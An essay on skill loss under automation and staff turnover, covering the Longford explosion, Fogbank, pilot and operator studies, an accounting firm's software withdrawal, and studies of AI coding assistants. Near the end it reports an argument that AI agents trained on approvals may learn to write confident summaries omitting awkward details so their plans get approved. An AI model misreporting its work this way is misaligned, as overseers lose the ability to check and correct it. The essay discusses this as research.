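A fairly short diagnosis would have saved the plant. Without hot oil, the vessels downstream would become dangerously cold, so someone had to stop cold liquid from reaching them and, once they were cold, keep hot oil out. But the operators thought of a stopped oil pump as a production problem and did not know it was dangerous.

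The number of alarms in the control room made matters worse. Conlin and O'Meara, who later used the evidence from Longford to try out a method of assessing staffing, report that operators received hundreds or thousands of alarms in a twelve-hour shift. One operator testified to receiving 8,500 in a single shift, though not necessarily the shift of the accident. That is about twelve a minute, which leaves about five seconds to notice each one, decide what to do and do it.

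Many of these were nuisance alarms, because Esso had begun running part of the unit colder than before to recover more ethane, which kept readings close to their alarm limits. Nobody had ranked the alarms by importance. When an alarm sounded at about 8:20 because the oil pumps had tripped, the panel operator, Jim Ward, apparently ignored it.

Recent experience also misled the crew. In June 1998, the unit had repeated trouble with hydrates, ice-like solids that form from water and gas and block pipes. This drew a lot of attention because it interrupted production. On the day of the accident, the crew wrongly thought hydrates were part of the problem. Conlin and O'Meara consider this a typical case of people matching an unfamiliar fault to a familiar rule.

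A much better precedent had gone almost unnoticed four weeks before the explosion. On 28 August, the unit had also lost its flow of hot oil, and vessels had become abnormally cold, though not cold enough to turn brittle. Staff did not file a report because they used the reporting system for injuries and near-injuries, not for process upsets (Hopkins, 2003, *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*). The Commission thought a report on the August event would probably have revealed both the danger and the remedy.

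A 1975 operating manual, which staff called the Red Book, already contained the remedy, an instruction to shut down the absorption towers if the flow of oil stopped. The manual that Esso issued in the 1990s did not mention the problem. One control-room technician learned of the Red Book only after the accident, when he found out that a colleague had a photocopy in his locker.

This suggests that preventing the explosion did not require an expert. The fault was unfamiliar to the crew, but somebody had foreseen it at least 23 years earlier, and a crew that followed the old instruction promptly would probably have avoided the disaster, even without understanding the reason for it. But the Red Book did not explain the danger either, so a crew that had already let the vessels freeze could not have learned from it to keep the hot oil out.

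#### Who knew about the danger

The judge who later sentenced Esso said that only one man on site, a maintenance fitter named Vandersteen, had understood the danger. Vandersteen saw the ice and got out just before the explosion. He had learned about the hazard from the Navy, not from Esso.

The judge may have overstated this slightly. According to the Victorian Coroner, a production co-ordinator named Shepard said he had realised that a blow could crack very cold steel. In the last few minutes he tried to steer the warm oil away from GP905, but Ward misheard his instruction over the radio.

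These two men make it hard to describe Longford as a loss of experience. The Commission noted that the people who gathered around the leaking exchanger had more than 200 years of service at the site between them. Their understanding of the plant lacked one connection, between a stopped oil pump and brittle steel, and nothing in those years had gone wrong badly enough to teach it to them. Long service teaches people about the upsets a plant often has, but it prepares them much less for rare ones unless somebody explains them.

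Esso did employ people who could have explained it. Before 1998, its risk engineers had studied a set of possible failures in Gas Plant 1, and at least two involved steel becoming brittle in the cold. Conlin and O'Meara report that the operators took no part in the study and that the results stayed with the risk engineers. Esso had also planned a systematic hazard study of the unit for 1995 and kept it in the budget every year until 1998, but never carried it out. The Commission found it inconceivable that such a study would have missed the danger.

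#### Blame, and the missing engineers

Esso told the Royal Commission that its operators had caused the accident. The company's final submission singled out Ward. The World Socialist Web Site's *Sit-in at Esso gas plant after worker blamed for explosion* (1999) reported that his fellow operators responded with a sit-in.

The Commission criticised the way Ward had handled the pump alarm, but it rejected Esso's explanation. It found that neither operators nor supervisors knew the dangers of losing the oil flow, and that this was "directly attributable to a deficiency in their initial or subsequent training" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 1999). They also had no current procedure to follow. A court later convicted Esso of eleven breaches of safety law and fined it a record two million Australian dollars, and the judge held that Esso alone was responsible for the events.

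The effect of the engineers' move to Melbourne is less certain. Hopkins, a sociologist who wrote a book on the accident, considers it one of the necessary causes. Without engineers on site, he argues, nobody dealt properly with faults in the plant's modifications, so operators got used to running the unit with alarms sounding. There was also nobody to warn them against restarting the warm oil.

Esso replied that a data link let engineers in Melbourne see what the plant was doing, and that the plant manager was an engineer. The data link was a weak substitute because it carried only the readings from the computerised controls, which covered about 30 percent of the unit's instruments. Paper charts recorded much of the rest, and operators threw them away after use. The Melbourne engineers also didn't monitor the plant continuously, since they worked mostly on projects.

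Even an engineer on site might not have recognised the danger. Esso's operations manager told the Commission that, before the accident, he had no idea that losing the oil flow for any length of time would be a hazard. The Commission called the lack of training and procedures the "real causes" and treated the engineers' move as less important. Hopkins suggests that it did so partly because the law required Esso to provide training and procedures. His argument that the move mattered is plausible, especially for the years before the accident, when engineers on site could have noticed how cold the unit was running and asked why. It is weaker for the morning of the accident, because whether an engineer would have stopped the restart depends on which engineer was there.

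Longford lost its engineers through transfer, while its operators stayed on site. Most of the instruments were nearly thirty years old, so automation had not replaced the operators' practice, but it did help to hide the fault. When the liquid leaving the tower became too cold, an automatic override restricted its flow, and the level in the tower rose. Operators saw the alarm for this override so often that they thought it normal.

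### Fogbank

The clearest of the three cases of expert attrition involved no automation. It concerns Fogbank, the code name of a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped, but it needed more when it set out to refurbish the W76. In a March 2009 audit, GAO found that the National Nuclear Security Administration had kept few records of how it had made the material. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left.

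Their successors rebuilt the process from the surviving records, but the product failed to meet the standard. They eventually traced the failure to a missing impurity, Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained in its journal. The finished material depended on this impurity, which had been present in the original ingredients but was absent from modern ones. The original makers had never recognised this. GAO put the cost of the production problems at $69 million and the delay at a year or more.

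Even interviews designed to draw out tacit knowledge could not have recovered the secret from the veterans, because they did not know it. They had made good material because their ingredients happened to be right. They might still have helped by recognising early that the new batches behaved differently from the old ones, which would have narrowed the search.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) argues from the GAO audit that poor planning and incompetent management mattered at least as much in the Fogbank case as the shortage of trained staff or modern buildings. It adds that the agency had been making the material successfully since spring 2008. The Center had a stake in the argument, because it opposed senators who wanted new weapons and new facilities to build them, and it was answering a *Washington Post* article that used Fogbank to illustrate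 the weapons programme's shortage of trained people and modern facilities. But its reading has support in the audit, which found that the agency had a plan to manage the risk of remaking Fogbank and did not carry it out effectively.

The two explanations are compatible. Better managers would not have known about the impurity either, but if they had attempted full production a few years sooner, they would have found the same failure early enough to solve it before the Navy needed its warheads. The staff who remade Fogbank could run a batch, see it fail and try again. The crew at Fukushima had only a few hours, and the crew at Longford had about four.

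## How people lose the ability to take back control

An operator who has traced a falling water level to a faulty sensor still has to switch the feedwater valve to manual and hold the level by hand. To do this, the operator needs to know the real level, which way it is moving, how far open the valve is and how much steam the turbine is drawing. The operator also needs the manual skill to move the valve by the right amount and then wait. The level may dip before it climbs, so the operator has to plan ahead, working out what the vessel will do over the next few minutes and whether to reduce power in the meantime.

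An operator's understanding of the current state of a process can go out of date within minutes of handing control to a machine, but with enough time the operator can rebuild it from the displays. Manual and planning skills last much longer, but once they have faded, operators need practice to regain them. Nearly all the research on both kinds of loss concerns automation and disuse, not retirement.

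### The out-of-the-loop problem

People are *out of the loop* when they lack a current picture of a process because the automation has been running it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, which hid the fault from the pilot much as a level controller hides a leaking pipe. When the autopilot stopped flying the aircraft, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

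AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) reports that 72 percent of 151 respondents thought it difficult to regain control when the automation reaches its limits and disconnects, and 68 percent thought the tasks pilots then face could be beyond them. These are opinions, and pilots may overestimate or underestimate their own abilities.

The best-known experiment on the problem is *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), by Endsley and Kiris. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. They compared five arrangements, ranging from people making every decision to people watching the program make every decision. Then the program failed, and people had to decide without it.

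Low awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The other main result, as summarised in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002), was that people who had kept an active part in the decisions stayed more aware and were better able to do the task by hand. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program choose a route can agree with it without comparing the options, which they would have to do if they were choosing the route themselves.

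Kaber and Endsley later tried ten degrees of automation on 30 students, who had to eliminate as many coloured boxes as they could before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. In some trials the automation switched off three times, for a minute each, and the students had to carry on by hand. In others the researchers froze the simulation at random moments and asked what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next. This is a standard way to measure *situation awareness*, a person's understanding of what is happening.

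While the automation worked, students did best when they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out, and worse when the computer also helped make the plans. Endsley and Kaber gave fuller results in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). According to Willems and Heiney's summary, students recovered better from a failure if they had helped carry out the plans. They recovered more slowly if the automation had let them line up targets well in advance, perhaps because they had been thinking about later targets and had lost track of the current ones.

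But awareness was higher at some of the more automated levels, so it does not necessarily fall with each task the machine takes over. Which tasks the person keeps seems to matter more. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar result from pilots using an automated targeting aid. They responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they made the final decision to release the weapon than when the computer did everything.

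Kaber and Endsley count the decay of manual skill as part of the out-of-the-loop problem, but it needs a different remedy from losing track of the process. A display that shows what the automation has been doing can restore an operator's understanding of the process, but not the skill of adjusting a valve by hand.

### How fast unused skills fade

The broadest evidence on disuse comes from a 1998 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues. They combined 189 data points from 53 articles. Because the studies scored people on different scales, Arthur and colleagues expressed each loss as an effect size, *d*:

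*d* = (average score after the gap − average score before it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. Within a day of training, the change in the average score, measured in standard deviations (*d*), was close to zero. After more than a year without practice, it was about −1.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person after such a gap did worse than about 92 percent of people had done before it. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones.

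An effect size does not show whether somebody can still do the job. Suppose newly trained operators hold a water level to within 4 centimetres of its target on average, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A loss of 1.4 standard deviations would raise the average error to 5.4 centimetres. That would matter a great deal if the reactor shut down at an error of 5 centimetres, but hardly at all if the limit were 30. The effect sizes also describe people who stopped practising altogether, whereas a control-room operator still watches the process every day. Thirty years of use may also protect a skill better than a training course does.

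In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, had them stop flying for four months and then tested them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots' "hand-eye" skills of scanning the instruments and moving the controls survived surprisingly well, provided they had learned them well. However, the pilots had become significantly worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

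### Airline pilots without their automation

Airline pilots are a closer match to control-room operators because they work regularly but leave much of the work to automation. Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, about 620 of them in the previous year. In their early training, all 16 had practised flying by hand without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows the pilot what control movements to make. Only two still practised this, even occasionally.

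The pilots could still fly the aircraft. When they flew by hand without the flight director, nearly all kept to their assigned course, and most of the time they stayed within 10 knots of their assigned speed and 300 feet of their assigned altitude. They did worst with some of the automation still on. During a missed approach, the climb that follows an abandoned landing, they strayed from their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when they flew by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, compared with 2 of 32 when both were off. Casner and colleagues suggest that the fast pace of this phase overwhelmed the pilots' scanning and control skills, though pace alone cannot explain why they did better with both aids off. Taking over part of a job can evidently be harder than taking over all of it.

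The pilots did much worse at navigating. In normal flight a computer follows the route, and none of them ever practised navigating by the older radio beacons without referring to the computer. When Casner and colleagues took the computer away, 15 of the 16 pilots tuned the beacon correctly and 15 flew to it without trouble, so almost all of them still knew how to use the equipment. But they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors.

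Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults and secretly turned off the system that would normally have announced them.

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Who checked other instruments | Who diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter wrong | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
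| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, and nearly all eventually identified the airspeed fault. Yet 15 of the 16 followed the false reading until the aircraft was close to stalling. The usual response to a stall warning is to lower the nose and add thrust. After the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust, and half of the pilots set off the warning four or more times. Many pilots could not promptly use what they knew to control the aircraft.

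The experimenters had periodically asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following along when the automation was flying, and so lost the practice it would have given them. This explanation is plausible, but 16 people is a very small sample for a correlation, and the same pattern would appear if some pilots were less able or less interested to begin with.

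The study also has no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it cannot prove that their skills had declined. Decline is the most likely explanation, though, because the pilots said they had practised beacon navigation a great deal in their early training. On a real flight, the other pilot would also have caught some of the errors, but the second pilot in the simulator carried out orders without offering advice.

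Other studies are less reassuring about manual control. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. Their performance fell below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate on all five. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots land by hand using the basic instruments, and measured how far each aircraft strayed from the radio beams that mark the path to the runway. The pilots formed four equal groups: short-haul captains, short-haul first officers, long-haul captains and long-haul first officers. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so they get little practice at landing.

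The long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and fleet type predicted accuracy better than anything else. Recent practice mattered significantly more than the time since flight school, total flying experience or experience on the same type of aircraft. The earlier *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) also found that practice and training had a significant effect among 57 pilots.

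These results conflict less with Casner and colleagues' than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations as errors, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small ones too. A pilot whose skills have declined may fly a less steady approach and still stay within the limits. However, Haslbeck and Hoermann could not assign pilots to fleets at random, and long-haul pilots may differ from short-haul pilots in other ways, such as age or fatigue.

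The finding about total experience suggests that long service is a poor substitute for recent practice, which is a concern for a plant that counts on its veterans to take over in an emergency.

### The dispute over the degree of automation

The more a process is automated, the less involved people might be expected to be. Designers have hoped that a medium amount of automation would keep people involved and still give most of the benefit, but *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the results of the few early studies as mixed.

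In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues did a meta-analysis of 18 studies that varied the degree of automation. Each study measured how well people did the task while the automation worked. Each also measured their performance when it unexpectedly failed, their awareness before the failure, or both. With more automation, people performed better and had a lighter workload in normal running, but they were less aware before a failure and performed worse after it. The researchers call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

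In *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, nuclear researchers Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015) write that more automation tends to reduce monitoring and make it harder for operators to regain manual control after a failure. However, their framework rests largely on a literature review, and much of the work they reviewed is about students.

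Jamieson and Skraaning, who run simulator studies of nuclear operators, pressed this objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), pointing out that only four of the 18 studies had used anyone other than students. In one of the four, more automation helped airline pilots during normal operation. In another, it made military personnel worse at a drone-routing task that was not part of their job. A study of air traffic controllers found no consistent relation between the degree of automation and any of its measures, including performance after a return to manual control. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the meta-analysis may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours but offers little basis for designing a control room.

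In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own test. Licensed operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, a replica control room driven by a computer model of the whole plant. As they tested the plant's pressure relief system, a computerised procedure system gave them help that rose from none in three steps. At some point a valve failed to close. The degree of automation did not significantly affect the crews' workload or how they dealt with the valve. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

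Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). The most damaging is that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, whereas in the experiment a valve in the plant failed and the procedure system kept working. An aid that keeps working might well give a crew more help with faults when it automates more of the task.

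The crews faced something like a failed feedwater pump with a working steam-generator level controller, rather than a controller acting on a bad sensor reading. Wickens and colleagues are right on this point, and the experiment doesn't show what happens to a nuclear crew when the automation fails. It does suggest that heavily automated procedures don't necessarily make experienced crews worse at handling faults elsewhere in the plant, which is also part of their job.

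Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of awareness, for which operators reported which readings were important, not their current values. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a real difference in how crews handled the fault. It did not measure performance in normal running, so it could not show a trade-off between normal performance and fault handling.

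The fifth objection from Wickens and colleagues was that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the crews' own ratings. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, as the lumberjack effect would predict. In their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning describe what appears to be the same experiment and mark the ratings as support for the effect. They also defend the methods, noting that similar experiments in the same laboratory had detected the effects their designers expected.

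The slides describe three further studies. In the first, at a French simulator, automated procedures made normal work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. But the participants were mostly engineers, worked alone, and did not have to use the automated system. In the second, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when it ran into trouble. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators were out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After experts reviewed these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. This study was exploratory and did not compare degrees of automation, so it is suggestive at best. In the third, experts classified six realistic scenarios by degree of automation. The two researchers could not reproduce this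 classification from records of what the automatic devices had done, and different ways of counting supported almost any other classification. The degree of automation in a complex plant may therefore be hard to measure.

Automation can reduce even professionals' awareness of what is happening. Willems and Heiney tested 16 certified air traffic controllers on working equipment with simulated traffic. More automation lowered the controllers' awareness overall and raised their workload, although on some measures awareness was lowest with partial automation. Where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they tended to rate performance higher with more automation. The controllers had never seen the tool before, so part of the loss of awareness may have come from learning it. The study did not test what happened when the automation failed.

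The trade-off is well supported for simple tasks but unproven for experienced crews in complex plants. Wickens and colleagues call its application to real work an open question. Both sides of the debate have also tested whether operators lose track of what the process is doing, not whether they lose skill. Their experiments change the degree of automation for only minutes or hours, while skills take months to fade. A plant's operators could show no trade-off in such an experiment and still lose their manual skills over ten years.

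### Successors who never ran the process by hand

Casner and colleagues' advice on keeping up manual skills assumes that pilots first master them, and they warn that a change in training, particularly less emphasis on hand flying, could invalidate their findings. Their 16 pilots had spent most of their careers in automated aircraft but had learned to fly without the automation. They retained manual control because they had once practised it until it needed little thought. A successor who joined a plant after automation took over the valve never had that practice, and a study of how people forget skills cannot measure the effect of never having learned them.

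The same caution applies to Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding that recent practice outweighs total experience. It may be partly true that new operators who practise can control a valve as accurately as the veterans they replace, but the study doesn't show that a plant loses little overall when its veterans retire. All of the pilots were qualified to land by hand, so the study compared different amounts of practice among people who had already learned the skill. It also measured only how accurately they flew, not whether a recently practised newcomer could plan ahead or recognise a strange fault as well as a veteran could. Casner and colleagues found that those skills were the weakest even in experienced pilots.

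The licensed crews in Jamieson and Skraaning's simulator probably had a similar advantage. They presumably knew how the pressure relief system behaved before they used the computerised procedures, so they could compare each step on the screen with what they expected to happen. That knowledge may be why more automation did not lower their awareness. An operator who learned the job from the screen would have less knowledge to check those steps against.

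Students in automation experiments resemble the successors of retiring staff in that they are new to the task. But experimenters choose tasks that a student can learn in an afternoon, and they usually teach the manual version first. When the automation fails, the students therefore struggle mainly because they have lost track of a simple task they know how to do. A successor in a power plant may also have to work out how the process behaves while trying to control it.

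Researchers could directly test whether findings from veterans apply to the people replacing them. They would train one group of new operators to run a simulated plant by hand before giving them the automation, and a second group with the automation on from the start. After some months of supervising it, both groups would face the same controller failure. If the second group did much worse, the findings from veterans would overstate how well their replacements can take over. In practice, the groups' training would have to differ less than this, because nuclear operators still have to practise manual control in a simulator to qualify. However, they practise in scheduled sessions, when they know something is about to go wrong.

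## How skill loss stays hidden and interrupts the training of successors

Few jobs have anything like the nuclear operators' simulator test. Without one, people can lose a skill over several years before anyone finds out, and newcomers can work those same years without learning it.

### An accounting firm that switched off its software

A Finnish accounting and IT company with nearly 1,000 employees discovered by accident that its staff had lost skills. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and added more interviews in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

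The firm kept the books of other companies, including energy companies with a lot of equipment. A company spreads the cost of a machine over several years as depreciation, and the amounts in its accounts can differ from those in its tax return. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000 and in the first year writes off €20,000 in its accounts but €25,000 for tax. An accountant has to record the €5,000 difference and carry it forward, and do the same for every other machine, every year. Mistakes build up and are hard to trace later.

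In 2008 the firm began using software made for this job. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method. The software then calculated the depreciation for both purposes, allocated the differences and produced a report laid out like the tax office's own form. It also supplied answers to likely questions from tax officials. Its maker updated it when the law changed.

The software worked well, but in 2015 senior managers withdrew it because they wanted one accounting system for the whole firm. The replacement had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do much of the work in Excel again, and they found they no longer knew how.

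The accountants could not properly warn the managers because they did not know everything the old software did. The new system lacked the function that allocated the depreciation differences, which had been left out as a "luxury feature". An accountant recalled that it took a year to notice the omission. By then the balance sheets did not match, and a client was asking how it could trust the firm's figures.

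The firm had to hire consultants from the software's maker to trace the missing amounts. Meanwhile the accountants studied the tax rules and worked out the old software's methods by comparing its past results with their own calculations. Managers ran workshops, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The firm could take that long because an accountant can correct a wrong tax report afterwards.

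### How reliance feeds on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a diagram of feedback loops that starts with a burdensome task. People can make the task easier slowly, by doing it attentively until they become good at it, or immediately, by handing it to software. The firm's accountants chose the software, which was so reliable that they became complacent and stopped doing three things that had kept them skilled.

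The accountants lost awareness of the work itself. The software had a help function that explained each calculation, but they rarely opened it. They also neglected to maintain their skills. One accountant, whom the researchers call Amy, often tuned out during training on new tax rules because the software would apply the rules anyway. And they stopped checking the output, although they were legally responsible for it. When the tax office asked about an item, another accountant copied the software's explanation into the reply.

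As the accountants' skills faded, the task became harder to do without the software, so they had more reason to rely on it. The managers reinforced this cycle. The software saved time and the firm did well, so they saw no reason to enforce training. They required only one accountant, the "key user", to attend outside courses and pass the material on. With less pressure to keep up, the other accountants' skills faded further.

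This explanation fits the interviews well, but the researchers derived it from them and have not tested it on other firms. Only four interviewees had experienced the skill loss themselves, and nobody had measured their skills before or after. "Complacency" may also be too harsh a word. Overworked accountants had little reason to recheck reports that were always right, and they spent the time they saved on other work the firm wanted done.

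### Why neither staff nor managers noticed

Before 2008, the accountants' reports often contained errors or unclear items, and the tax office wrote back about them. These letters were a nuisance, but they showed the accountants what they had misunderstood. The software almost eliminated the letters. An accountant who understood depreciation and one who did not could then submit the same correct report, so neither the tax office nor a manager looking at results could tell them apart.

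The accountants could not easily tell either, because people usually discover they have lost a skill when they try to use it, and the accountants had no occasion to try. The help function may have made matters worse, because they felt reassured that they could look up an explanation whenever they needed one. Managers did not assess anyone's knowledge of fixed assets. John, the team leader, said that all was well as long as the software was in use, which was a reasonable conclusion from the evidence he had.

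If a plant's level controller always keeps the water at the correct level, the plant's records show that the controller works, but they contain almost no information about whether the crew could manage without it.

### When the person who could tell leaves

The key user disagreed with the decision to withdraw the software and left the firm soon afterwards. John only then began to understand how much the rest of the team had forgotten.

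Rinta-Kahila and colleagues treat this departure mainly as a loss of knowledge, but it probably also exposed gaps in the remaining staff's skills. While the key user was there to answer questions, the team as a whole could still do the work, and nobody had to find out which members could do it alone.

As far as the published account shows, the key user did not retire, but retirement would have the same effect. It would also remove someone able to judge the others' skill. A person who has never controlled a steam generator's water level by hand will find it hard to tell whether a colleague is doing it well. There is some reason for concern at American nuclear plants, which lost instructors faster than operators in the early 2020s.

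Skill loss can stay hidden even while a firm still employs an expert. Carol, who headed the accounting unit, knew fixed assets very well and had joined the firm before it withdrew the software, yet she was surprised to learn how little the accountants knew. She found out when she asked one of them where some figures in a tax report came from, and the accountant said they came from the software's report. Anyone with Carol's knowledge could have asked that question years earlier, but once a firm's last expert has retired, nobody there would recognise a bad answer.

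### Fewer tasks for beginners

Amy had not managed fixed assets before the software arrived, so she had never fully learned to do it by hand, rather than learning the skill and losing it. She said it would be good to understand the basics, but that people don't fully work out things they have already automated. She was the accounting firm's equivalent of Bainbridge's later generation of operators, and she worked in the same office as people who had once done the job by hand.

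Beginners usually learn on routine work because mistakes there do little harm and the answers are known. An accountant who has calculated depreciation for a hundred ordinary assets can spot an unusual case. But routine work is also the easiest to automate, and the cases left over are hard ones that an employer would not give to a beginner.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, cites several economists who model how juniors lose the means of acquiring tacit skill when firms automate entry-level tasks. Fan also cites early studies that found junior hiring declined at firms that adopted AI. These declines could mean fewer experts later, but they don't show that the juniors who are hired learn less.

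### Learning with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps with the work. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding errors.

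The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme hosted the research. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the difference is large (about 0.74 standard deviations) and unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, although four people in the other group and none in the AI group ran out of time on the second task.

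The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a supervisor of AI-written code most needs. This is probably because participants without AI got more practice. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical participant with AI ran into one.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

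| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
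| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people in the top three rows scored about as well as those without AI, or better. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so the benefit probably came from the effort to understand. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in Trio, and would then have learned more with or without AI.

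The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure skills built over years. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so they were veterans learning a new tool rather than juniors in training. Beginners might learn even less by delegating because they have less general knowledge to draw on, or they might benefit more from good explanations.

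### Code that people review but did not write

GPT-4o only answered questions in a chat window. Newer AI agents carry out many steps by themselves, and developers often review code they took little part in writing. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) cites a study of 54 students who built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The students with the agent scored substantially lower on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for.

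In an experiment by Oertel and colleagues, 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short program alone and another with an AI chat. The experimenters then planted errors in both programs. On average, participants searched their own program 20 percent faster and found 11 percent more of the errors. Yet only 36 percent said they understood their own program better. Some of the others may not have noticed a difference, or a minority may have accounted for most of the gap. The programs were very short, and people had just finished working on them. The gap could be much wider in a large system that several people maintain for years.

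In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers describe agents that write code faster than people can understand it, so code enters the product before anyone could explain it. The paper calls this "comprehension debt". When such code fails, some developers ask the AI to find and fix the fault and rely on automated tests to confirm the fix. That often makes sense, but they miss the practice in diagnosis that Shen and Tamkin's participants without AI got from their errors. Students run into the same problem sooner. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes some who accepted code they did not understand and got stuck weeks later, when they had to change it.

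Code review used to train people. A practitioner quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) calls knowledge transfer the primary outcome of review, because reviewers see unfamiliar parts of a system. If there is too much code to read properly, the team loses some of this training as well as the check on the code.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the strongest version of the argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent asks for approval again and again, its user gets tired of reading the details and starts approving out of habit. The user also does less of the thinking that would keep their judgement sharp. If the developer then uses these approvals to train the next version, the system may learn to make its plans easy to approve, for example by writing confident summaries that leave out the awkward parts. A falling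 rejection rate could mean that the agent has improved or that its user has stopped checking, and nobody can tell which from the approval record alone.

The last step in this argument goes beyond the accounting case, where the software did not learn from its users. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns people using AI for their own work, not overseeing agents. One study it relies on measured brain activity in 54 people writing essays. The claim that tired users approve too quickly is well grounded. It is plausible that approving agents' work for months erodes the approver's expertise, but the paper does not establish this.

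Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise in real time. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, since users seldom read them closely. The accounting firm's experience supports this doubt, as its accountants ignored clear explanations that were one key press away.

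### Whether successors need the old skills

A new worker may not need everything the veterans knew. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research in which people who lost knowledge of a task gained knowledge of the system that performs it. They also cite a study of business software that found no loss of skill. An operator who thoroughly understands a digital level controller might diagnose its faults better than a veteran of the analog plant.

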